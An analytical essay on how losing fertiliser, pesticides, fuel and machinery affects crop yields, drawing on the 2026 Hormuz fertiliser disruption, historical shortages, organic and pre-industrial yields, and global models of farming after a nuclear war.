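At the end of October, Rahman (2026) reported in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* that the region's exports were still down 70%. Two weeks earlier, Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* that shipments out of the Gulf had largely stopped for more than six months.

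#### Prices and export controls

Just Food, citing World Trade Organization (WTO) figures, reported that urea rose from about $400 a tonne before the war to more than $850 in April, then fell to $453 in June. Clarksen (2026), in *WTO data confirms Strait of Hormuz fertilizer trade disruption is easing*, gives a partial resumption of shipping as one reason for the fall. That is hard to reconcile with the WTO's finding, quoted by Just Food, that fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz had stayed "close to zero". Clarksen's other reasons are more convincing. China let its producers export urea again, and demand dropped after the Northern Hemisphere's spring sowing.

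IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) found in September that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels. Soon afterwards, China announced two more rounds of urea exports, according to *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) from IFDC, a fertiliser research organisation. India then sought 1.7 million tonnes and received offers as low as $352 a tonne, but could buy only 410,000 tonnes at those prices.

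Phosphate stayed expensive because sulphur was scarce. By August sulphur accounted for about 65% of the cash cost of making DAP or the similar monoammonium phosphate (MAP), compared with 10–20% normally, and some factories had shut down (IFDC, 2026). Many farmers can get by for a while on the phosphate already in their soil, but African smallholders often have no such reserve.

Governments made the shortage worse by restricting exports to protect their own farmers. The WTO found that export licences, limits and bans imposed after the closure could affect up to 15% of world fertiliser exports, though it expected the real loss to be smaller. Russia stopped Kazakh sulphur exports from crossing its territory. In the model that Arita and colleagues used, a small tightening of controls in Russia, Egypt and Indonesia would remove another 1 million tonnes of urea from the market and raise the price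 by $29 a tonne. A severe tightening would remove 3.5 million tonnes and add $134. China exported only 260,000 tonnes of urea in 2024, when its controls were strict, but 5.8 million tonnes in 2025.

#### What farmers did

The American Farm Bureau Federation surveyed more than 5,700 farmers in early April, and about 70% said they could not afford all the fertiliser they needed. That share varied with when farmers usually buy. Farm Policy News' *70% of Farmers Can’t Afford All Needed Fertilizer, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 67% of farmers in the Midwest had bought fertiliser before the war, compared with 19% in the South. In the Midwest, 48% could not afford all they needed, while in the South 78% could not. The survey did not measure how much less fertiliser farmers used, and they have some reason to stress their difficulties to a lobby group.

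Brazilian farmers bought less monoammonium phosphate (MAP) and instead imported a record 1.7 million tonnes of triple superphosphate, which contains no nitrogen, between January and September. Bangladesh shut four of its five fertiliser plants. When the crisis began, India was buying nearly two-thirds of its imported nitrogen from the Gulf. Fixed retail prices shielded its farmers, though, and it had enough fertiliser for the crops sown in June and July, according to IFPRI's *Iran war*. Farmers in East Africa were more exposed because they get about a third of their fertiliser from the Gulf and pay high transport costs, and their governments cannot afford subsidies on India's scale.

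#### A near-record harvest

On 4 December the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast a world cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026, 1.7% less than in 2025 but still the second-largest on record. The forecast has risen since late May, when it was 2,982 million tonnes, according to MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026). FAO also reported that food prices in November were 5.4% higher than a year earlier, a small rise for such a large disruption.

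Much of the 2026 crop was safe because, when the war began, farmers in the northern hemisphere had already sown their winter wheat and many had bought fertiliser for the spring. IFPRI adds that the Gulf exports very little grain, so the war did not directly take food off the market, unlike Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Any larger effect should come in 2027. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) argues that farmers' decisions this autumn will determine next year's harvests. FAO already expects South African farmers to plant about 10% less maize because of high input costs and a strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that brings drought to southern Africa. FAO also forecasts the first drop in world rice production in four seasons. El Niño will make it hard to tell how much of any loss was due to fertiliser.

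FAO (2026) forecasts that world cereal stocks will rise by 1.8% by the end of the 2026/27 season. Larger stocks would help in a bad year, but much of the increase is wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine because fighting around the Black Sea has disrupted exports. A nuclear war could similarly keep a good share of the world's stocks from reaching the countries that need them.

### How the cases compare

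The table uses the estimates above. Cuba's harvest figure is the one derived from the fall in diet.

| Case | Inputs lost | Harvest | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1989–94 | 80% of imported fertiliser and pesticides, 86% of Russian oil | Home-grown food down 22–30% | Calories down 18–40%, no mass famine |
| North Korea, 1990s | 70–80% of fertiliser, most machinery idle | Grain down 20–40% | About 240,000 to 1 million deaths |
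| Russia, 1990s | About 85% of fertiliser | Yields down about 20%, total grain down 38% | Calories steady, much less meat |
| Ukraine, 1990–2000 | About 90% of fertiliser | Grain yields down 45% | Herds shrank, no famine |
| Sri Lanka, 2021–22 | Most fertiliser and pesticide imports for about six months | Main rice crop down 37%, tea down 16% | More than a quarter short of food in 2022 |
| Hormuz closure, 2026 | 83% of Gulf urea exports in April, 11% of world fertiliser shipments | World cereals down 1.7% so far | No general shortage |

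Hunger depended more on how much spare grain a country had than on how much of its harvest it lost. Yields probably fell at least as far in Ukraine as in North Korea, but Ukraine had been growing far more grain than its people could eat and feeding much of it to animals, while North Korea had no surplus. After a global loss of inputs, grain exporters could suffer the largest falls in yield and still feed themselves, while countries with little spare grain could starve after smaller falls.

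All of these losses were milder than a worldwide one because the rest of the world kept producing and trading. Cuba went on importing food and some oil. North Korea got grain and fertiliser from governments that regarded it as an enemy, and Sri Lanka could borrow to buy rice and urea. Russian and Ukrainian farmers kept some tractors running, and nearby factories could supply them again as soon as they could pay. China had spare urea during the Hormuz crisis, but importers would not have that supply after a war that involved China or led it to keep its fertiliser at home, as it did in 2024. The climate was also close to normal, apart from North Korea's floods and the El Niño now developing.

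Some of these countries were nevertheless worse placed than many would be in a global loss of farm inputs. Cuba lost half its food imports along with its farm inputs, and was under an American embargo. North Korea's government stopped hungry people from travelling and trading. Russia and Ukraine lost harvests that better-run farms might have kept, because they were replacing their whole economic system. Sri Lanka's farmers had a few weeks' warning and no fertiliser ration. In the Hormuz crisis, fertiliser went to whoever could pay, not necessarily to the fields where it would have added the most grain.

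## Are organic, pre-industrial or smallholder yields a fair guide?

Researchers who estimate yields without industry often start from organic farmers, farmers from before synthetic fertiliser, and present-day smallholders who buy very little. Each group farms without some modern inputs. The table gives typical yields in tonnes per hectare.

| | Wheat | Unmilled rice | Maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All farms today, world average | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
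| Organic farms | 1.9 in the United States, 6–8 in the best conditions | About 4 in India | 7 in the United States |
| Before synthetic fertiliser | 0.8 in the United States, 2 in England | 2.3 in Japan | 1.6 in the United States |
| Smallholders with few inputs | 1 in Afghanistan, without irrigation | 2.5 in Madagascar | 2 in sub-Saharan Africa |

Yields differ as much between places as between methods. American organic farmers harvest more maize per hectare than the average grower worldwide, because the Corn Belt has deep soil and warm, wet summers. A low-input yield is therefore most useful when compared with what the same land produces with normal inputs.

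### Organic farms against their neighbours

Organic rules ban synthetic fertiliser and most synthetic pesticides. Several research teams have pooled field comparisons to estimate how much less organic crops yield per hectare than conventional crops. *Comparing the yields of organic and conventional agriculture* (Seufert, Ramankutty and Foley, 2012) found an average gap of 25%. According to TABLE's summary of the research, the gap was 13% with the best organic practices and 34% where the two systems were most comparable. De Ponti, Rijk and van Ittersum (2012), in *The crop yield gap between organic and conventional agriculture*, found an average gap of 20% across 362 comparisons, but suspected that it would be larger across whole farms and regions.

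The most optimistic figures come from Ponisio, M'Gonigle and colleagues (2015), in *Diversification practices reduce organic to conventional yield gap*. Organic yields averaged 19% below conventional ones across 115 studies, but the gap shrank to 8% where only the organic plots had crop rotations, and to 9% where only they grew several crops together. The two smaller gaps are not like-for-like comparisons, because conventional farmers can rotate their crops too, and their yields would also rise.

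Newer research gives similar estimates. *Organic Compared to Conventional Crop Yields* (2026), a review from a German centre for organic farming, puts the yield gap at 15–25% for all crops and 30–40% for many cereals and potatoes, and attributes it mainly to a shortage of nitrogen. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* reanalysed 318 cereal comparisons to illustrate a statistical method and found a gap of 27%. In India the average gap is only about 5%, perhaps because farms there are small enough for families to tend each plot closely.

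The average gap between organic and conventional yields is about the same on American commercial farms as in the trials, though it is wider for several staple crops. Kniss, Savage and Jabbour (2016), in *Commercial Crop Yields Reveal Strengths and Weaknesses for Organic Agriculture*, used survey data from more than 10,000 organic farmers and found an average gap of 20% across all crops. Organic maize yielded 65% as much as conventional maize, wheat 66%, soybeans 68% and potatoes 38%. Multiplying average American yields in the survey year by these ratios gives about 7 tonnes of maize per hectare, 1.9 of wheat, 2.2 of soybeans and 18 of potatoes.

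A country without industry would probably lose much more than this. Organic farmers still have diesel for the tractors they rely on to plough and hoe the weeds that other farmers spray. They can buy seed, spare parts and approved biological pesticides. Many also get nutrients from farms that use synthetic fertiliser. Benjamin Nowak and colleagues found in 2013 that French organic farms got 23% of their incoming nitrogen, 73% of their phosphorus and 53% of their potassium from conventional farms, in manure and other materials.

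Field comparisons also leave out the land that organic farmers use to build up nitrogen. A trial compares organic and conventional wheat in a year when both fields grow wheat, but the organic field may have spent the previous year or two under clover. Barbieri's doctoral thesis, *Can the availability of mineral nutrient be an obstacle to the development* (2018), estimates that organic rotations worldwide contain 27% less wheat, rice and maize than conventional ones. If a farmer with 100 hectares of wheat went organic, about 73 hectares would stay in wheat, 18 would go to fodder and 9 to beans or peas.

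Suppose the conventional wheat yielded 8 tonnes per hectare and the organic wheat yields 6, a gap of 25%. The wheat harvest falls from 800 tonnes to 438. If the beans yield 3 tonnes per hectare, the farm produces 465 tonnes of food crops, 42% less than before. Cattle can turn the clover into milk and meat, but people get back only a small part of its energy. A country short of food could sow beans instead of clover, though most of the nitrogen that beans fix leaves the field in the harvest.

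### A whole world without synthetic nitrogen

One organic farm can buy manure from a neighbour who uses fertiliser, but that source would disappear if every farm were organic. Barbieri, Pellerin and colleagues modelled such a world in *Nitrogen availability is likely to challenge organic farming production* (2020; full study published in 2021). In their model, cropland would produce 57% less food energy, counting animal feed, and a shortage of nitrogen would cause 77% of that loss. People would have 36% less food.

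The thesis, which reached almost the same results, explains the method. The model divides the world into squares about 10 kilometres across and assigns each an organic crop rotation. It adds up the nitrogen from manure, legumes and other sources, then lowers the yield of each crop that gets too little. The world's cropland had an average shortfall of about 30 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Production fell sharply in much of North America, northern Europe and East Asia, but rose in some areas of Brazil, Mexico and southern Africa, partly because the organic rotations there contained more legumes.

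The food supply falls less than crop production because the model also changes the number and location of the world's livestock. It cuts pig and poultry production, which depends on grain, by 94% and puts cattle, sheep and goats where their manure is most useful. The share of non-fodder crops fed to animals falls from 40% to 11%. If today's livestock stayed as they are, they would need more feed than all the world's cropland could grow. A government could slaughter pigs within weeks of a war, but breeding and moving the grazing animals that the model relies on would take years.

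A different model gives a similar loss for Europe. *Modeling Organic Agriculture Expansion in the EU* (Muntwyler, Lugato and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fully organic farming in the EU and the United Kingdom would cut grain and tuber production by 56%. The loss of mineral fertiliser caused the largest part of the drop, followed by weaker protection against pests and weeds, then the change in crops. Total plant growth fell by only 23%, because much of the land still grew well but produced clover and grass instead of grain and tubers. The two results are not fully independent, since Muntwyler and colleagues took their crop rotations from Barbieri's research.

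Ukraine's grain yields fell by about 45% in the 1990s, more than the yield gap in most organic trials but less than the loss in these models. This is roughly as expected, because Ukrainian farmers still had a little fertiliser and did not have to put land under clover.

The models assume that farmers still have machines, fuel and good seed, so they are too optimistic about those inputs. But they also leave out some nitrogen that a desperate country could use. Barbieri's main scenario returns no sewage to the fields, and adding what existing treatment systems could recover raised crop production by 7%. Some grid squares also have more manure than they need while others have too little. Moving the surplus could add about 8% to the world's food if there were enough fuel to transport it.

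Keeping even part of the fertiliser supply would make a large difference. According to *Nitrogen* (2021), an announcement of a study by the French research institute INRAE, at least 60% of the world's cropland could be farmed organically without leaving people short of food if the other 40% still got synthetic nitrogen. This would also require keeping more grazing animals near crops, halving food waste and cutting the average diet from 2,890 to 2,200 kilocalories a day.

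### Yields before synthetic fertiliser

Old harvest records have the advantage of coming from farmers who had no diesel, synthetic nitrogen or modern pesticides. Cole and colleagues report that Japanese rice in 1870 yielded about 40% less than the world average in 2000, and American wheat in 1860 about 70% less. They combine the two into an estimated loss of 60%. The world averages were 3.9 tonnes per hectare for rice and 2.7 for wheat, so the older yields were about 2.3 and 0.8 tonnes. American maize averaged about 1.6 tonnes per hectare from the 1860s to the 1930s, with hardly any improvement.

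Japan's rice yielded well partly because farmers transplanted and weeded it by hand and spread human waste on the fields. Flooding also suppresses many weeds, and microbes in the water fix some nitrogen. American wheat farmers had plenty of land and few workers, so they gave each hectare little labour or manure. In the middle of the century, English farmers harvested about 2 tonnes of wheat per hectare and French farmers about 1.

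The choice of country and date therefore makes a large difference. Cole and colleagues put European wheat yields today at seven times the pre-industrial level. That is about right for France, which now gets around 7 tonnes per hectare, but English yields have only about quadrupled since 1850. The English yields of 1850 also relied partly on inputs, since farmers rotated wheat with clover and turnips and some bought guano, bones and imported cattle feed.

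Historical yields also usually count only the land under the crop. In the medieval three-field system, farmers left a third of the arable land bare each year. A wheat yield of 1 tonne per hectare sown is therefore 0.67 tonnes per hectare of arable land, or 0.55 tonnes after setting aside 180 kilograms of seed for each hectare sown.

Farmers after a war would have some advantages over their ancestors, including much better maize seed. Maize grown without nitrogen in the Indiana experiment yielded 3.5 tonnes per hectare. Even if saved hybrid seed cut that by 35%, it would still be 2.3 tonnes, well above the old American average. Modern wheat has no such advantage unless it gets some nitrogen. Fields in rich countries also hold decades' worth of phosphorus and potassium.

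Modern knowledge would help too. Farmers in 1860 did not know that bacteria in legume roots fix nitrogen, and many did not know that fungi cause crop diseases. Cole and colleagues add that people could now compost human waste to kill more germs before spreading it, and control some insects without industrial pesticides. These methods cost little, but someone has to teach them to people who may have no internet or working phones.

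On the other hand, a farmer in 1860 had grown up doing the work, owned the tools, drove trained animals and sowed seed suited to the district. Most people who would have to farm by hand after a war have none of these. Some land that needs pumped water could become useless. A few pests have also spread since 1860. The Colorado beetle, which can strip a potato field, became established in Europe only in the 1920s.

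Cole and colleagues expect most of these problems to be short-lived and think that stored food could help to bridge the gap. That seems optimistic, because they estimate that the world stores enough food for about four months on a near-vegan diet with little waste, while an ox takes about four years to reach full strength. Pre-industrial yields are therefore a more plausible estimate of what farmers could reach after several years than of the first harvest worked by hand. In a country that still has diesel, these yields are probably too low even for the first year, because the soil would still hold some nitrogen.

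### Smallholders today

Smallholders typically work a hectare or two with family labour, but many in China and India use large amounts of fertiliser. Ethiopian wheat growers, most of whom also use fertiliser, harvest about 3 tonnes per hectare. Across sub-Saharan Africa, farmers apply roughly 20 kilograms of nutrients per hectare, about a sixth of the world average, and harvest around 2 tonnes of maize per hectare.

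Fertiliser explains only part of the difference between that maize and a 10-tonne crop in Indiana. In the African field, a kilogram of nitrogen might add 10–20 kilograms of maize, so applying 100 kilograms would raise the yield from 2 tonnes to 3 or 4. By that measure, fertiliser accounts for at most a quarter of the gap.

The calculation gives a very different answer if it starts in Indiana. Without nitrogen, the yield in the experiment fell from 10.1 tonnes to 3.5, which removes about four-fifths of the gap. Both calculations are right, because nitrogen adds much more to the yield of a crop that also has good soil, reliable rain, hybrid seed and few weeds, and removing it therefore reduces that yield more. The calculation that starts in Indiana is the relevant one for a rich grain district after a war. It also suggests that such land would yield more than African smallholdings for some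 years, provided farmers could still plant, weed and harvest it.

Soil and weather limit smallholders' crops even when the farming method changes. *Organic farming with smallholder input rates cannot close the yield gap* (Bautze, Unternährer and colleagues, 2026) compared organic and conventional crops at two sites in central Kenya, where both received only as many nutrients as local smallholders use. Neither system reached the yields the land could support, which the researchers blamed on scarce nutrients, pests and diseases, and declining, unreliable rain. Even at these low nutrient rates, organic crops usually yielded less than conventional ones.

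When Barbieri estimated how new crop rotations would change global production, he had little data for places where farmers now get less than 55% of the attainable yield, so he assumed that going organic would not reduce yields there. The Kenyan trials suggest that this assumption is somewhat too optimistic. Most long-term trials are elsewhere. *An open-access dataset of global experimental yields* (Sawadogo and Ben-Ari, 2026) contains 322 comparisons of conventional farming with organic or more diverse systems, and only 4% came from Africa.

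Poverty lowers yields in ways that have little to do with how a crop responds to fertiliser. A family without an ox may have to wait to borrow one and plant late. In the hungry months before harvest, people may work on a neighbour's land for food while weeds take over their own maize. Many fields have also lost nutrients for decades because their owners could not afford to replace them.

After a war, a grain farmer in Ukraine or Iowa would start with much richer soil than today's smallholders have. But smallholders have skills that this farmer lacks, such as storing seed, weeding by hand and spreading risk over several crops. Smallholders today can also buy food or find paid work after a bad harvest, which might be impossible after a war.

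Smallholders' present yields are a good guide to what they would harvest if trade stopped but the climate stayed normal. Cole and colleagues estimate that African yields are only 1.3 times the pre-industrial level, so farmers there have less to lose per hectare than Europeans do. But many of them already have too little to eat, so even a small loss could be deadly.

### Which way each comparison errs

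The last column of the table gives the likely error in using each set of yields to predict what a mechanised farm would harvest in a normal climate after losing all its inputs.

| Source of yields | Missing inputs it reflects | What those farmers still have | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic field comparisons | Synthetic fertiliser and pesticides | Diesel, machines, bought seed, nutrients from conventional farms | Much too high |
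| Models of a fully organic world | The same, plus nutrients from conventional farms | Diesel, machines, bought seed, well-placed livestock | Too high, though less so if farmers use sewage and grow more food legumes |
| Pre-industrial farms | Nearly all modern inputs | Skilled workers, hand tools, trained animals, local seed | Too high at first where workers, tools and animals are lacking; too low later where soil and seed are better |
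| Low-input smallholders | Most fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and often company seed | Skills, hand tools, some fertiliser, markets | Too low on rich soil if there are enough workers and tools; too high if there are not |

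## What yields do the global models predict without industry?

In the late 1960s, contractors for American civil defence made some of the first estimates of how losing farm inputs in a nuclear war would affect harvests. Global estimates came much later and put the long-run loss of the main grains at between about a third and 60%. Much of that range exists because the teams made different comparisons.

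### The Stanford estimates for American crops

In *U.S. Agriculture* (1969), Brown and Pilz looked for weak points that earlier damage assessments, which dealt mainly with fallout, might have missed. Both worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Brown and Kruzic did their fertiliser study a year later.

The fertiliser estimates use one national response curve for each crop, combined from the curves for many farming districts. A response curve plots the yield of maize or wheat against the dose of fertiliser. In 1964 American farmers applied only a quarter to a half of the dose that would have given the largest harvest. Because the curves flatten as the dose rises, that was enough for about 80% of the maximum yield for maize and 85–90% for wheat. With no fertiliser, yields on the curves were 45% of the maximum for maize and 50% for wheat. The maize harvest would have fallen by 44%,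 from 4.1 billion bushels to 2.3 billion, and the wheat harvest by 41%, from 1.3 billion bushels to 765 million.

The curves don't show how quickly this would happen, but the maize trials Brown and Kruzic described suggest the full loss would come by about the second harvest.

A partial shortage would do much less harm, again because the curves flatten. In the heavier of two attacks that the institute studied, about half of the chemical industry survived, and Brown and Pilz estimated the resulting crop loss at no more than 20%. Brown and Kruzic found that American nitrogen plants could make 50% more than they were then producing. An attack that destroyed 30% of capacity, as their attack on manufacturing did, would therefore have left enough for normal output (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05) if the plants still had gas and power. Destroying the 50 most important ammonia plants would have left about a third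 of normal output.

Brown and Pilz were as worried about fuel as about fertiliser. They assumed that three-quarters of farm produce depended directly on petroleum, and estimated that an enemy who destroyed more than half of the country's refining capacity could cut its farm output by 40%. They called this about the worst case imaginable and expected the real loss to be smaller. They considered draft animals and hand labour the only alternatives to tractors, and thought neither was feasible.

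They looked at each input separately. If the effects of losing fertiliser and fuel multiplied, the maize harvest would be about a third of normal (0.56 × 0.60 = 0.34). Fallout would have done less damage than either loss, taking 8% to 18% of the calories in the most productive farming region, depending on the month of the attack. Even with all these problems together, they expected farms to grow more than the survivors needed, and thought the greater danger was failing to get the food to them.

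These percentage losses are probably too low for American maize today. The harvest in the study works out at about 4 tonnes per hectare, and a modern crop yields much more, so it could lose a larger share. In the Indiana experiment, maize that never received nitrogen yielded 65% less than maize that received it every year.

### Machines, hands and nitrogen in the 1985 assessment

One section of *Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Agricultural Productivity* (Harwell and Cropper, 1985), part of the SCOPE assessment, assumes normal weather and considers only the loss of fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. It adds up the energy and labour used to grow crops in different countries, mostly with data from the ecologist David Pimentel. The table shows four of the cases, per hectare.

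| Crop | Labour, hours | Fuel, litres | Synthetic nitrogen, kg | Yield, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, United States, 1983 | 10 | 112 | 152 | 6.5 |
| Maize grown by hand, Nigeria | 620 | None | 11 | 1.0 |
| Rice, Liaoning province, China, 1979–81 | 3,045 | 73 | 191 | 8.1 |
| Rice grown by hand, Borneo | 1,186 | None | None | 2.0 |

The Nigerian maize yielded 85% less than the American, but this gap doesn't measure what an Iowan farmer would lose, because the soil, climate and seed also differ. The Chinese rice is more informative. Farmers in Liaoning had some machinery and diesel, but they also spent about 300 times as many hours on each hectare as American maize growers, and harvested more grain. A crop with plenty of nitrogen can evidently yield very well when people do most of the work.

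Harwell and Cropper reported that yields had risen three- to fourfold in developed countries since 1940 and about twofold in developing ones. They gave no overall percentage for the loss without industry, but losing all of that growth would cut yields by 67–75% in developed countries and about 50% in developing ones. These figures are better treated as upper limits, because some of the growth came from better varieties that farmers would still have, at least for crops whose seed they can save.

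A shortage of labour could also limit the harvest. Growing grain entirely by hand takes about 1,200 hours a hectare, with a third spent on tilling and half on weeding, so someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could manage 1.7 hectares. A country with too few farm workers would leave some land unsown, and its total harvest would fall by a larger percentage than its yield per hectare.

The assessment also gives a reason not to add the yield lost for lack of fertiliser to the yield lost in a nuclear winter. In simulations of British wheat at 5–10 °C below normal, the crop grew so slowly that the soil alone could supply enough nitrogen. Harwell and Cropper caution that most of the world's arable soils can supply less nitrogen than British soils.

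### How Cole and colleagues reached 60%

The estimate in Cole and colleagues involves no crop model. They started from the historical yields described earlier, about 40% (Japanese rice) and 70% (American wheat) below the world averages for 2000. The midpoint is a loss of 55%. World yields had risen since 2000, so they rounded the loss up to 60%. The step from 55% to 60% amounts to assuming growth of about 12%:

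0.45 ÷ 1.125 = 0.40

Actual growth has been faster than that. The same two historical yields are about 50% and 78% below today's world averages of 4.7 tonnes per hectare for rice and 3.6 for wheat, and the midpoint is 64%.

The choice of countries matters much more than the updating. English wheat yields in the mid-nineteenth century were 26% below the world average for 2000. If the team had used English wheat instead of American, the midpoint would have been a loss of 33% rather than 55%. The 60% is therefore a rough, cautious assumption. Cole and colleagues treat it as one, and write that a significantly smaller fall may be reasonable to expect.

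### A regression on today's fields

To get more precise estimates, one for each region, Moersdorf and colleagues modelled maize, rice, soybean and wheat on a grid of cells about 9 kilometres across at the equator. These four crops together supply 57% of the calories in the human diet.

For each cell they collected the crop's yield around 2010 and the amounts of nitrogen, pesticide and irrigation it received. No world map of farm machinery existed at that resolution, so they used a map of tillage methods and assumed that farmers who till with heavy machines also sow and harvest with them. They took each cell's temperature, moisture and soil classes from other maps. They left out phosphorus because farmers usually apply it along with nitrogen, which makes the two effects hard to separate. They also dropped cells with less than 100 hectares of the crop, which removed between 44% and 72% of the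 cells, depending on the crop, but no more than 3.2% of production.

They then fitted a regression, which finds the weights that best connect the inputs to the yields:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here μ is the expected yield, each x is an input or a class of climate or soil, and each β is its weight. Yields can't be negative, and a few are far above the rest, so the team assumed they follow a gamma distribution with mean μ. The logarithm on the left, called a log link, makes the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen dose in the data to the lowest cuts the predicted yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. A field with both reductions would keep 34% of its yield (0.55 × 0.61).

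To predict yields after a worldwide loss of electricity, the team put reduced inputs into the fitted equation.

| Input | Phase 1, the first year | Phase 2, after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nitrogen | About 12% of normal | None |
| Pesticides | About 10% of normal | None |
| Machinery | Normal, using stored fuel | None |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no electric or diesel pumps | The same |
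| Manure | Only from working cattle | The same |

The nitrogen figure comes from a forecast surplus of 14.5 million tonnes in 2020, compared with 118.8 million tonnes of use. The pesticide figure is a guess based on the nitrogen figure. Farmers could have much more than these amounts if the disaster came just before sowing.

Manure nearly disappears because people would eat most of the livestock and keep only enough cattle to pull ploughs. Cattle manure around the world contained 43.7% of 131 million tonnes of nitrogen, from 1.44 billion animals:

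131 million tonnes × 0.437 ÷ 1.44 billion ≈ 40 kg of nitrogen per animal per year

40 kg ÷ 5 hectares = 8 kg per hectare

Eight kilograms of nitrogen is enough for about 0.2 tonnes of wheat, by the budget given earlier. At the pre-industrial figure of 7.4 hectares per animal, the oxen would supply only 5.4 kilograms. Oxen fed on straw from the same land would mostly return nitrogen that the last crop took out. Human waste could supply more than twice as much nitrogen as the oxen, but the model leaves it out.

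The table gives the predicted loss of yield, weighted by how much each cell produces.

| Crop | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Weighted by the tonnage of the 2010 harvests, the four losses average about 31% in phase 1 and 44% in phase 2.

Soybean yields fall only 15% in phase 1 because the crop fixes its own nitrogen, but the loss reaches 42% once the tractors stop. In the model, machinery accounts for up to 36% of the soybean yield. Taking 36% off the remaining 85% would bring the total loss to 46%. The predicted loss is slightly smaller because some soybean growers have no machinery to lose. Rice yields hardly change between the phases, perhaps because so much of Asia's rice land is already worked without heavy machinery.

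The heaviest losses are in the most industrial farming districts. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yield. Maize losses in phase 1 are concentrated in the central United States, southern Brazil and southern India, and along the Nile. In phase 2 they spread to Argentina, Ukraine, South Africa and northern China.

### Problems with comparing places

The regression uses fields that already get few inputs to estimate what a field in Iowa would yield without them. Soil in Iowa would still hold some nitrogen for the first harvest and phosphorus for years, so the predicted phase 1 losses may be too high. They could also be too low, because farmers who already work with few inputs have the tools and skills to do it. The data are thinnest in Africa, where they would be most useful. Maps of pesticides and machinery have large gaps there, and the team had to drop many African cells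 before fitting the model.

Moersdorf and colleagues expect the true losses to be larger than their estimates, mainly because they had no data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' ability to change methods. That is probably right for maize, because it depends on hybrid seed. But a regression can attribute to one input the effects of others that usually accompany it. Farms with tractors tend to have better seed, more money and often better land, so some of the 36% that the model attributes to machinery in soybean is probably the effect of those. The harvests in Liaoning also make it doubtful that yields would fall by a third if enough people replaced the tractors. The estimates therefore already include part of the loss from poor seed, attributed to other inputs, and subtracting a further amount for seed would count some of it twice.

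A separate problem is that the shape of the equation makes the model greatly underestimate how much grain a small ration of fertiliser would add. With a log link and no other terms, each extra kilogram of nitrogen raises the yield by the same percentage, so the last kilograms add the most grain, whereas in real crops the first ones do. If the nitrogen on a wheat field is cut in four equal steps, from the highest dose in the data to nothing, the model predicts that the first cut removes 14% of the original yield and the last only 9%. On Broadbalk, starting from 192 kilograms, the first cut removes 17% and the last 29%.

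Some of the weights are wrong. The model predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which surprised Moersdorf and colleagues, who suspect that mismatched maps are the cause. Removing that effect could raise the phase 2 loss for rice from 35% to about 40%. The paper also gives two figures for how much rice depends on nitrogen, 45% and 18%, without reconciling them.

The method used to calculate the losses probably exaggerates them. It compares the predicted yield after the disaster with the actual yield in 2010, rather than with the model's own prediction for 2010, and counts any predicted gain as zero. Suppose that no inputs changed, and that the model's predictions were 20% too high for half of the fields and 20% too low for the other half. The high predictions would count as no change and the low ones as a 20% loss, so the world would seem to have lost 10% of its yield.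 The model is known to overestimate low yields, and its estimates tend to be too close to the middle of the range.

This may help to explain why Africa appears to lose about 26%, with little difference between the phases, although many of its farmers have few inputs to lose. Pumped irrigation along the Nile accounts for some of the loss. The published losses could therefore be too high or too low. The model fitted the 20% of cells held back for testing reasonably well, especially for maize, but that shows only that it describes today's farms, not that its predicted losses are accurate.

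### A random forest and partial cuts

*Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* (Ahvo, Heino and colleagues, 2023) uses a random forest, a method that doesn't assume yields follow any particular curve. The forest averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts fields into groups through a series of tests, such as whether they get more than a certain dose of nitrogen, and uses each group's average yield as its prediction for the fields in that group.

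The team divided the area of each of 12 crops into 25 climate zones by warmth and rainfall, so the model compares a Finnish field with fields in similar parts of Canada, Russia and China. They cut fertiliser, pesticides and machinery by 25%, 50% or 75%, and the model in effect estimated yields from fields in the same zone where farmers already use that little. They left irrigation, manure and the number of farm workers unchanged. The results therefore apply better to a country with reduced imports than to a world without electricity.

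A 50% cut in all inputs lowered modelled world maize production by up to 26% and wheat production by up to 21%. A 75% cut lowered maize production by nearly 40%. Most of the decline came from the loss of fertiliser. With the 50% cut, wheat production fell by 48% in Germany and 39% in France, but only 1% in Australia. Maize production fell by 47% in Argentina and 34% in the United States. Total crop production fell by more than half in Denmark, the United Kingdom and New Zealand.

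Ahvo and colleagues compared each result with the model's own prediction for normal inputs and kept the predicted gains in the world totals, which avoids the exaggeration in the other model. Oddly, though, a 25% cut lowered world wheat production by 15%, while a 50% cut lowered it by only 20%. On Broadbalk the same two cuts in nitrogen lowered the yield by 17% and 32%. Coarse data may be one reason the model predicted so little further loss, since the 28,000 cells in one wheat zone had only 30 different nitrogen rates.

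The random forest model may also underestimate how much yields depend on pesticides. In a Finnish study based on expert interviews, the estimated loss from a severe pesticide shortage was 30% for grain and 50% or more for potatoes. In the model, cutting Finland's pesticide use by 75% reduced yields by 12% for barley, 14% for potatoes and 25% for wheat.

The team also ran the model with all of these inputs set to zero, which would be the closest match to a world without industry. They used this run only to check the model, and took the result, "an appreciable yield", as a sign that the model was robust. *Data for article Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more* (Ahvo, 2023) provides maps of the zero-input yields, so anyone could multiply them by harvested area to get a world total.

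That total would need to be treated with caution, because a random forest can only average yields that real fields have produced. It could never have predicted a harvest close to zero, so the check proves very little. In a zone where every farmer uses some fertiliser, its prediction for zero fertiliser would be the yield at the lowest dose anyone there applies.

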